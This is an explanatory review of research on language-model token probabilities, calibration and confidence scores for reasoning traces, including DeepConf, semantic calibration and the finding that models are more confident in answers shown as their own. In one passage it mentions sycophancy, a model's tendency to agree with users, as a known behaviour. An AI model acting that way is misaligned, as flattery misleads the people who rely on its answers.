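Across the tasks Yang and colleagues tested, a base model's branching factor was typically two to five times that of its post-trained version. The gap was largest at the start of the output, where post-training could reduce the branching factor from about 12 to about 1.2. This raises the geometric mean of the recorded values from about 0.08 to about 0.83. For the Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

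No single stage of post-training accounts for the drop. The developers of OLMo-2, an open family of models, released versions from several stages, which made it possible to measure each stage separately on story writing. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. These are the reductions at each stage:

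| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

In a third model family with public versions from each stage, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a form of reinforcement learning then reduced it to 2.17.

Yang and colleagues suspected that post-training mainly changes how answers begin. They proposed that a base model already has narrow distributions after an opening like "Sure" but rarely writes one itself. They tested this with a method called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of the text, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's top-token probability was low. Most of these interventions came early in the output, and the branching factor then fell quickly. On exam questions it fell more slowly, but still substantially.

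This result is consistent with the idea but does not prove it. The small model supplies words where the large one is uncertain, so the procedure directly removes some uncertain choices, whatever effect the new words have on the rest of the text. Inserting equally probable words that do not sound like an assistant would have been a useful comparison.

Some reinforcement learning changes the distributions much less. Wang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They had the trained model write solutions, computed the entropy at each position with both the trained and the base model, and marked the fifth of positions with the highest entropy under each. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%. Entropy hardly changed at positions where it was low to begin with, and it tended to rise where the base model was most uncertain. Their training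 method included a setting that encourages the model to keep exploring, so other methods may have a different effect.

Most of the concentration at predictable positions is therefore present before post-training. Post-training often changes the probabilities at the remaining positions, where several continuations are reasonable. These can include the position where the model gives its answer.

### The probability of an answer letter

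*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) studied that position with multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave nearly 20 open models 25,316 questions from four datasets, covering general knowledge, school science, arithmetic and graduate-level science. Each prompt contained three solved examples and asked for a single letter, A, B, C or D. The researchers read the probabilities of the four letters at T = 1, rescaled them to add up to one, and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Reasoning models first wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers then read the probability of the final letter.

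This design avoids the problem of word endings and punctuation because it measures only the token that carries the answer. If a model gives the answer letter a probability of 0.99 and is often wrong, easy tokens elsewhere in the text cannot explain the high value.

On question after question, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was correct. Müller and colleagues call this polarization. It appeared in several model families, and the polarized models were usually worse calibrated than their base versions, whose probabilities were more spread out. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were the notable exception.

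Polarization is different from overconfidence, where confidence is higher than accuracy. A model that gives 0.99 to every answer and is right 99% of the time is polarized but not overconfident. Its confidence values are still useless for finding the few wrong answers.

The comparison with base models is imperfect because, under the researchers' prompt, these models put on average only 24% of their probability on the four letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. Suppose a base model gives B a probability of 0.12 and the other three letters 0.04 each. After rescaling, B has a confidence of 0.50, although the model would usually have written something other than a letter. The researchers found the unscaled values misleading because they mostly reflected how well a model followed the format. Rescaling fixes that, but the base models' values still describe a case that would rarely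 occur when sampling from them.

Reasoning models split into two groups:

| Models | Reasoning before the answer | Probability of the final letter |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), Magistral (Mistral) | Settles on one option early | Nearly all on one letter |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller distilled versions), Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Considers several options | More spread out |

In the second group, calibration was about as good as in the base models or better, but the reasoning was much longer. In the study's other experiment, which compared ways to score longer answers, Qwen3's reasoning version averaged 6,827 tokens per response on graduate-level science questions, and the larger gpt-oss model averaged 1,754.

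The Magistral result is less secure than the others because the model often failed to finish its reasoning. Before recording its confidence, the researchers stopped the reasoning after 4,096 tokens, deleted any incomplete final sentence and added their own sentence saying that the model should now give one letter.

Yang and colleagues found especially low branching factors in DeepSeek's distilled models, while Müller and colleagues found probabilities spread across the answer letters. Both findings can be right because the branching factor averages over thousands of tokens, most of them predictable, whereas the answer letter is a single token at the end. A model can be nearly certain of most tokens as it discusses two competing answers and still be unsure which letter to choose.

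The study is observational because Müller and colleagues compared finished models and could not change one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed. The reasoning models' results group by company more than by size or architecture, which makes differences in training a plausible cause, but the companies do not disclose enough about their methods to identify the cause. The link between exploring several options and spread-out probabilities is also a correlation, since a training method could produce both without one causing the other.

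### Answers presented as the model's own

Post-trained models usually receive text in a chat template, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. Base models usually don't, so comparing the two can mix up the effects of training and format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated these effects by running each instruction-tuned model with and without its template. It tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

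Instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and adding the template raised it to 0.22. The models' probabilities became less reliable even though accuracy improved at both steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed a model a four-option question with one option given as the answer, in either the assistant's message or the user's. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, using P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

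Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own. These are the average differences across the six models:

| Method | Extra confidence in the assistant's answer | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Seven-step scale | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% refers to the seven-step scale. Only the first row concerns a token probability used directly as a confidence value, and the gap there is smaller. The gap also varies widely between models. On the seven-step scale, it was 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

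The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, including ones it would never have chosen, so the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. Wording may also account for some of the difference, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

Models give an answer higher confidence when it appears in their own message than when it appears in the user's. This is surprising because language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would favor the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as one it must have had good reason to give, though they did not test this explanation separately. They found the same gap on arithmetic problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions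 without listed options, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 7.6 points with P(True) and 22.2 points on the seven-step scale.

Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This requires no retraining and removes the extra calibration error shown in the table, but it adds a second request for each answer. The resulting values are still too high. Since only one of the four options can be correct, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

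## What happens when token values are combined into a step or answer score?

A reasoning step can have a hundred tokens, and a full trace (one sampled chain of reasoning with its answer) can have tens of thousands. Scoring a step or answer requires combining the token probabilities into a single confidence value. Most of these probabilities are close to one, so the result depends heavily on how the formula treats the few that are not.

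### Five formulas

Let p_1 to p_n be the recorded probabilities of the n tokens in a step. The table shows the results of applying five common formulas to three steps. The first step has 95 tokens at 0.999 and five at 0.5. The second has 100 tokens at 0.999. The third is the first step plus 900 more tokens at 0.999.

| Score | Formula | 95 at 0.999, 5 at 0.5 | 100 at 0.999 | 995 at 0.999, 5 at 0.5 |
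|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1/n) Σ p_t | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Geometric mean | exp((1/n) Σ ln p_t) | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Product | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n | 0.028 | 0.905 | 0.012 |
| Minimum | smallest p_t | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the lowest tenth | (10/n) Σ p_t over the n/10 lowest | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.974 |

The five uncertain choices barely lower either mean. The first two steps differ by 0.025 in arithmetic mean and 0.034 in geometric mean, even though a model generating the first step again would make the same five choices in only about 3% of runs.

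The product separates these two steps clearly, but it also falls as the text gets longer. A text of 3,600 tokens, all at 0.999, has a product of 0.027, slightly lower than the short step with five even choices. Taking a mean corrects for length, but adding high-probability tokens then raises the score.

The minimum is unaffected by easy tokens, but it gives the same value to a step with one uncertain choice and a step with fifty. Under sampling, it also tends to be lower in longer texts, since each new token is another chance to draw something improbable. If one token in a thousand has a recorded value below 0.1, the chance that a text contains such a value is about 10% at 100 tokens and 99% at 5,000. The mean of the lowest tenth is a compromise, but adding easy tokens can still raise it. In the last column, where 900 easy tokens are added, the lowest tenth consists mostly of easy tokens,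 and the score rises from 0.75 to 0.974.

None of these formulas accounts for what the tokens mean. The first step would be as sound as the second if the five even choices were between "so" and "thus", but probably wrong if they were between adding and subtracting. In *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. An answer that repeats the date and names Buzz Aldrin contains many tokens that have little to do with whether it is right.

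Their remedy is to weight each token's log-probability by its relevance. They ask the model whether its answer is correct, ignore its reply, and use its attention (how much each earlier token affects the current one) as the token weights. Only some parts of the network give useful weights, so they select the ten that best predict correctness on a validation set of 1,000 questions. On three question-answering datasets, this weighting ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than the unweighted scores did, but it requires labeled answers and access to the network's internals.

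### The least likely tokens

A simpler approach is to discard the easy tokens. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure a trace's confidence as the mean of the lowest tenth of its token values. They wanted to know how well models reason in their most confident traces. They sampled 16 traces per problem at T = 0.7 from nine open models on six benchmarks, kept the most confident tenth for each model and benchmark, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning in a sample of those.

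They tested cut-offs from 5% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave the largest gap in mean confidence between correct and incorrect traces, 0.081 on average. That figure is an average of absolute gaps, so it doesn't show which group had the higher confidence. Incorrect traces had the higher mean in 24 of the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, including all six benchmarks for both Phi-4 and Gemma-7B.

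A more direct test compared the most confident of the 16 traces with another drawn at random, using 50 questions for each combination. The most confident trace's reasoning scored higher for four models, by up to 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower for the other five, by up to 0.134.

The worst result came from Phi-4-Reasoning, and the cause resembles the case in the last column of the table. In one trace, the model correctly worked out that a reader reads 83 pages a day, then repeated variations of "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. Repeated text is very predictable, so even the lowest tenth of values were high, which put the trace at the 96th percentile of confidence.

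Pathak and colleagues also looked at which tokens had low probabilities. Some were signs of trouble, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". Others were openings like "Okay" and "Alright", where another word would have worked as well. Low token probabilities can therefore reflect a free choice of wording as well as doubt about the mathematics.

Replacing the tail score with the mean log-probability of the whole trace hardly changed how the nine models ranked on reasoning quality. The rank correlation was 0.983, and only two neighboring models swapped places. This gives no reason to prefer the tail score for ranking models, though the two formulas may still select different traces.

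### Windows, tails and voting

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf, which looks for weak stretches of a trace instead of weak tokens. It also starts from a different token value, the negative average log-probability of the k most likely candidates:

C = −(1/k) × (ln P_1 + ln P_2 + … + ln P_k)

A high value means that the distribution is concentrated, although the minus sign makes this look like a measure of surprise. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, and their large negative logarithms raise the value. If Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the value is 1.42. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 3.08.

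The score cannot fall below ln k and has no upper limit, so it doesn't cluster near one, but it can't be read as a probability either. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out that it measures how peaked the distribution is rather than how likely the sampled token was. They set k to 20, so the most likely token supplies only one of the 20 terms, and most of the score comes from candidates that the sampler rarely picks. The calculation also requires raw probabilities, because truncation sets some candidates' probabilities to zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

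DeepConf averages these values over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, which gives a "group confidence" at each position. A trace's lowest-group score is its smallest group confidence, and its bottom-10% score is the mean of the lowest tenth of its group confidences. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then keeps the most confident traces and takes a vote over their answers, weighting each vote by the trace's confidence.

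The main experiments used five open reasoning models, four mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them for a vote. These are the average accuracies over 23 combinations of model and dataset, where plain majority voting scored 83.0%:

| Confidence of a trace | Weighted vote of all traces | Weighted vote of the top 10% |
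|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole trace | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest group | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Lowest tenth of groups | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| First tenth of the trace | 83.0% | 81.9% |

Weighting alone produced almost no gain. Most of the gain came from discarding nine in ten traces. The whole-trace mean accounted for 0.9 points of it, and the local scores added at most another 0.6 in this table. The end of a trace was more informative than the beginning, which Liu and colleagues also found when they moved a small window along their own traces.

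Results varied widely around the averages. Filtering by tail confidence raised accuracy in 16 of the 23 combinations and lowered it in six. In the headline result, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on the 2025 AIME. The same model fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on another competition, and Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6% to 75.7% on the AIME. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to traces that have high confidence but wrong answers.

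A second version of DeepConf saves computing time by stopping a trace once its group confidence drops below a threshold set from 16 complete traces. It also stops sampling new traces once the answers agree. With both rules, it used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a full vote of 512 traces. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, cutting off weak traces reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and stopping at agreement reduced it to 66 million.

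Separate tests have been less favorable. Liu and colleagues tried the tail and bottom-10% scores on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 128 traces per question. These are their accuracies on 300 test questions per benchmark:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
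| Bottom-10% confidence, top 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

Keeping a tenth of 128 traces leaves about 13 for the vote, compared with 51 in the original experiments. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to this smaller number.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven confidence-weighted voting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight traces per problem. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote. Before the correction, five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

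Clustered weights alone would produce much of this agreement. If every weight lies between 0.95 and 1, four votes add up to at least 3.8 and three votes to at most 3, so the weights can only break ties. Filtering is different because it uses the order of the scores, however small the gaps between them.

### Chain length as a rival explanation

Incorrect traces are often longer than correct ones, so any score that falls with length will seem to detect errors, even if it contains no other information about them. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests whether this explains why DeepConf's lowest-group score seems to detect errors.

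The audit used 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 16 for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Mallappa compared correct and incorrect traces only within the same problem, so that easy problems could not inflate the result, and left out traces that ran into the token limit before giving an answer. To remove length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of trace length and ranked the traces by what the line did not explain. The table gives the AUROC of each ranking, where 0.5 is chance:

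| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Token count predicted correctness better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. Once length was controlled for, the score was at chance on both datasets. The mean over the whole trace showed the same pattern.

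In a further experiment, Mallappa tested how length affects the lowest-group score. The experiment used traces of at least 6,144 tokens and computed the score on increasingly long prefixes of the same trace, which rules out differences between traces. As the prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the token values within each trace reduced the fall to about 0.15. Shuffling changes only the order of the values, so the fall depends mostly on that order.

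Confidence drifts slowly over long stretches of text. Averaging over a window of 2,048 tokens smooths out rapid jitter but not these drifts, and a longer trace has more chances to drift low. Artificial signals with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations but otherwise random timing fell even further, by 1.10 and 0.75. A low minimum can therefore appear even when the reasoning hasn't broken down.

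The length correction may remove too much, because some of what it discards could reflect real uncertainty. An uncertain model may write "Wait" and start again, which lowers its confidence and lengthens the trace. In the test, the score added nothing beyond the token count, which is trivial to compute, but the score could still be useful when length is not considered.

The audit's evidence is also limited. Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both correct and incorrect answers, and the 95% interval for the corrected MATH500 value is 0.372 to 0.607. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window, so their lowest-group score was the same as their mean. Fu and colleagues used larger models on harder problems, and Mallappa acknowledges that the relation between length and correctness may differ there.

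Output length alone was also a strong baseline in Althoubi's experiments, reaching an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark for a model with no reasoning training. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean entropy of a trace with a measure of how closely the model's internal state matches words of doubt when it finishes thinking. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this combined score outperformed established ones, both with and without a control for length. But half of the score comes from inside the network, so the result does not show that scores built from token probabilities alone would hold up under the same control.

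### Confidence from step to step

The same problems appear when a researcher scores each step of a solution separately. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 300 GSM8K problems, divided each solution into steps and averaged the token log-probabilities in each step. Zhao then converted this average, L, into a confidence value in four ways. These are the results for the first step, judged by whether the final answer was correct:

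| Conversion | Range over 300 problems | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| exp(L), the geometric mean | 0.906 to 1.000 | 0.254 |
| L rescaled linearly | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.265 |
| 1/(1 + exp(−L)) | 0.475 to 0.500 | 0.133 |
| 1/(1 + exp(−L − 1.5)) | 0.802 to 0.818 | 0.186 |

Each conversion gives the problems scores within a narrow band, and all four rank the problems identically. That ranking has a correlation of only 0.166 with correctness. The highest possible scores under the third and fourth formulas are 0.5 and 0.818, which they give when every token in a step has a probability of one and L is therefore 0.

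The third has the lowest calibration error only because 0.5 happens to be closest to the model's accuracy of 63%. The first two errors don't fit that accuracy, because if every value is at least 0.906 and 63% of the answers are correct, the error must be at least 0.276.

Using the fourth conversion, Zhao found that the calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Mean confidence barely changed, so the rise seems to reflect lower accuracy among the longer solutions. With confidence near 0.81, an error of 0.312 implies that only about half of the solutions with an eighth step ended in a correct answer. There were few such solutions (42 in one of the paper's tables and 25 in another), so the standard error of their accuracy is 8 to 10 percentage points. These long solutions may also have been worse from the start. Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so the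 figures cannot show whether the eighth steps were wrong.

Zhao's alternative measures uncertainty about the answer instead of the next token. After each step, the model completes the solution five times at T = 0.7, and the entropy of the five answers measures how much they disagree. In 221 of the 300 solutions, this entropy never rose from one step to the next by more than a tiny tolerance. Of these solutions, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total decrease in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness.

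The gap also appeared on the full GSM8K test set (93.2% against 81.7%) and on MATH-500 (63.7% against 30.4%). The full GSM8K results imply an overall accuracy of about 90%, far above the 63% in the first experiment with the same model. The paper does not explain the difference.

Solution length also matters, since longer solutions have more steps at which entropy can rise. After Zhao controlled for the number of steps, the correlation between steady entropy and correctness was still 0.179. When Zhao used steady entropy to choose which 221 problems to answer, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 65.6% when choosing the shortest solutions. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error rates were nearly the same, at 0.311 for steady entropy and 0.310 for length, and the entropy method needs about 25 extra completions per problem.

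## Should the probability of a sampled answer equal its chance of being correct?

Whether a confidence value is calibrated depends on what it is compared with. The probability a language model assigns while writing could be judged against how often the token comes next in human text, how often the model itself gives the answer, or how often the answer is correct. A value of 0.99 can be accurate in one of these senses and badly wrong in another.

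The first target applies to every token, even one that can't be true or false, such as a comma. A probability of 0.9 for a comma is accurate if a comma comes next in 90% of similar places. The second target is met automatically for a single token, because a sampler draws a token with a processed probability of 0.9 in 90% of runs. The probability of an answer with many possible wordings is harder to compute, because the probabilities of all the wordings have to be added up. The third target makes sense only for outputs that can be right or wrong, such as a date or a line of code that has to pass a test.

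For a coin flip, the chance that an answer is valid differs from the chance of the outcome it names. *Certain but not Probable?* gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten prompts about chance, five times each, with and without words such as "fair". Both models answered the coin prompt with "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.998 even when the prompt asked for a fair coin. That probability accurately estimates how often the models write "heads", which is always a valid reply, but it is about twice the chance that a fair coin lands heads. Both models could explain the correct odds in conversation, but spelling out the odds in the prompt didn't reliably bring their probabilities closer to them. When the prompt asked for a playing card "uniformly at random", DeepSeek's average probability for its pick rose from 0.6 to 0.994, while the correct value is 1/52, or about 0.02.

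### When high values are accurate

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with three possible answers. On every question, it assigns the answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which equal their true chances of being correct. The first answer is then right on 700 questions, the second on 200 and the third on 100.

Greedy decoding always gives the first answer, with a recorded confidence of 0.70, and is right 70% of the time. Sampling gives the first answer on 70% of the questions and is right on 70% of those, which adds 0.49 to its accuracy. The second and third answers add 0.04 and 0.01, for a total of 0.54. The mean recorded confidence is the same sum of squared probabilities, so it is also 0.54. Sampling therefore lowers both accuracy and mean recorded confidence by 16 points.

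| Decoding | Accuracy | Mean raw value | Mean processed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

At T = 0.5 the sampler gives the first answer more often, which raises accuracy to 0.65. The raw values also average 0.65, but the processed values average 0.83. The temperature setting alone causes this 18-point excess, since the model's own probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The processed value is too high for the first answer, which has 0.907 but is right 70% of the time, and too low for the second, which has 0.074 but is right 20% of the time.

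The same is true of values near one. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and these are their true chances of being correct. A sampled answer is then correct about 98% of the time, which matches the mean raw value. Nearly every recorded value is 0.99, and all the values are accurate. A histogram of confidence values therefore can't show miscalibration unless we also know how often the outputs are correct.

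### Matching the next token

Li and colleagues measured success against the first target. They took texts with a known continuation, such as reference solutions to GSM8K problems, and had Qwen2.5 models predict each token from the true text before it. They grouped the predictions by the top token's probability and calculated how often, in each group, the actual next token was the model's first choice, second choice and so on.

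These shares measure "correctness" only as agreement with the reference text, so a good synonym counts as an error, and a false statement counts as a success if the reference contains it.

When positions in GSM8K text were grouped into five bins, a small Qwen2.5 model's first choice matched the next token at 90.7% of positions in the top bin (0.8 to 1.0), and its second choice matched at only 3.9%. Agreement was lower in the lower bins and at lower ranks. The top bin is too wide to show whether the model is calibrated, because 90.7% is about right if the values in the bin average 0.91 but too low if they average 0.98.

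Li and colleagues also calculated the accuracy to expect from sampling in each bin:

expected accuracy = Σ_r p_r × c_r

Here p_r is the average probability of the token at rank r, and c_r is how often that token came next. This is the calculation from the three-answer example, except that the researchers measured the success rates instead of assuming them. If c_r equals p_r at every rank, the formula becomes the sum of the squares of p_r. Expected accuracy rose with top-token probability in models of all sizes. Larger models did better overall mainly because more of their positions fell in the bin above 0.9, not because they were more accurate at a given confidence.

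The kind of text matters too. The lowest bin held 6.01% of positions in short stories, 0.17% in answers to general instructions and none in GSM8K solutions. The stories, where confidence was lowest, also had the slope between probability and agreement closest to one on a logarithmic scale, which means that doubling a token's probability came closest to doubling its success rate. A slope of one doesn't guarantee calibration, however, since every probability could be too high by the same factor.

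Matching a reference token is very different from reaching a correct final answer, but low token probabilities did predict wrong answers. In solutions sampled from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell with the number of sampled tokens that had a probability below 0.1. It also fell with the number of positions where the most likely token had a probability below 0.3, regardless of which token was sampled.

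Li and colleagues then made the decoder greedy wherever the top-token probability was below 0.3. With a majority vote over 32 samples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 75.5% for the 1.5-billion one, but didn't improve for the 3-billion one. GPT-OSS-20B gained more, as its share of correct single answers on the 2024 AIME rose from 48.7% to 55.2%.

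This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that randomness does little harm at high-entropy positions, but the two groups used different cutoffs. A distribution of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 falls in Wang and colleagues' high-entropy group, yet its top probability is well above the 0.3 threshold. Li and colleagues also found that voting benefited most from sampling where the top token's probability was between 0.3 and 0.6.

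### The argument for always giving the best answer

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that nobody should expect the probability of a model's answer to match its chance of being correct. Their main example is predicting the tosses of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Predicting heads every time is right 70% of the time, while predicting heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). A model that aims for accuracy should therefore give "heads" a probability of one, even though "heads" has only a 0.7 chance of being correct.

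They distinguish three tasks that use the same output words, which can be illustrated with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that continues a sentence about a toss should match how people write, including any tendency to write "heads" more often. A model that predicts the toss should always name the more likely side, heads. A model that describes the coin should say "70% heads". Only the last task requires the model to state the probability of the event.

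Matching human text doesn't give event probabilities either, because people don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Their account of training explains why the values should rise after pretraining. Reinforcement learning scores individual outputs, so a model maximizes its expected score by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps the probabilities below one. Wagner and Abend therefore call it a "category error" to treat overconfidence in token probabilities as a failure of calibration.

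Instead, they recommend asking the model to state a probability, which they call second-order prediction. An accurate answerer then has a reason to report 70% when that is the correct probability. They acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but consider this a weakness that better training can fix without changing the goal.

The coin argument is sound for a model that samples its answers but weaker for greedy decoding. In the three-answer example, greedy decoding reaches the best possible accuracy, 0.70, and the recorded value is still 0.70. Giving the best answer every time requires a rule for choosing answers, but the underlying probabilities can remain calibrated. Wagner and Abend's definitions allow for this, since a predictor can consist of a learned distribution and a separate decision rule.

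Overconfidence is also weak evidence for their explanation, because other causes produce it. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 was enough.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, show how calibrated probabilities can help a model give accurate answers. They convert each sampled response into an answer of a fixed type; for example, "Very harmful, so five" becomes a rating of 5. Repeated samples give the model's distribution over ratings, and a function fitted on labeled examples corrects it. The decoder then returns the rating with the lowest expected error under the corrected distribution.

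That rating is not always the most likely one. Suppose the corrected probabilities are 0.40 for a rating of 1, 0.25 for 4 and 0.35 for 5. If the error is the distance from the true rating, the best choice is 4, with an expected error of 1.55, compared with 2.15 for 1 and 1.85 for 5. If the model put all its probability on the most likely rating, the decoder could not calculate these expected errors.

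Tomov and colleagues use a known theorem to show that no other rule based only on the model's distribution has a lower expected error. The theorem assumes a perfect correction, which a function fitted on limited data can only approximate. In their experiments on ratings, tool-use decisions and other tasks, correcting first still gave consistently better outputs than the alternatives.

### Calibration across wordings

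Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the third target on whole answers and found that many models meet it. They sampled 50 responses per question at T = 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. The probability of an answer k to a question x is the total over all texts z that express it:

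π(k) = Σ p(z | x)

The largest π(k) is the semantic confidence, estimated as the most common answer's share of the 50 responses. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the most common answer should be right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

The probability of one sampled text can be far below its chance of being correct, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If three wordings of the answer "Paris" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, a calibrated model is right on about 70% of such questions, although the one-word response "Paris" has a probability of only 0.3.

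Pretraining does not explicitly target semantic calibration, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked for a reason it should appear. A base model learns by reducing a loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. Suppose the most common answer has a share of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would lower its share to 60% and reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question. The researchers argue that training should already make such easy improvements.

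Only the first of the argument's three steps has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss. The second step, which has partial theoretical support, is the assumption that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

The third step accounts for the model writing one token at a time. To make Paris answers less common, the model has to adjust its first token, before any city name appears. That requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. The researchers proved that a small circuit can make the adjustment given these estimates, but not that training produces such a circuit.

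The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, since they can often estimate their likely answers from the question alone. Calibration may fail if a model reasons first, because it usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning. It may also fail after reinforcement learning or DPO, which don't use the pretraining loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. The results mostly fit the predictions:

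| Model | Answer style | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A word or a sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Reasoning first, mathematics only | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | A word or a sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Reasoning first, mathematics only | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder problems |

Base models that answered directly were about equally well calibrated at every size, even below a billion parameters. Calibration didn't depend much on accuracy either, so a weak model that was often wrong could have suitably low confidence.

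Base models that reason before answering are underconfident because the most common answer is taken as the final one. If 35 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 15 are spread over different wrong ones, the semantic confidence is 0.7. When many questions follow this pattern, the most common answer to them is almost always right, so 0.7 is too low.

The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same type of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. This fits the theory, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

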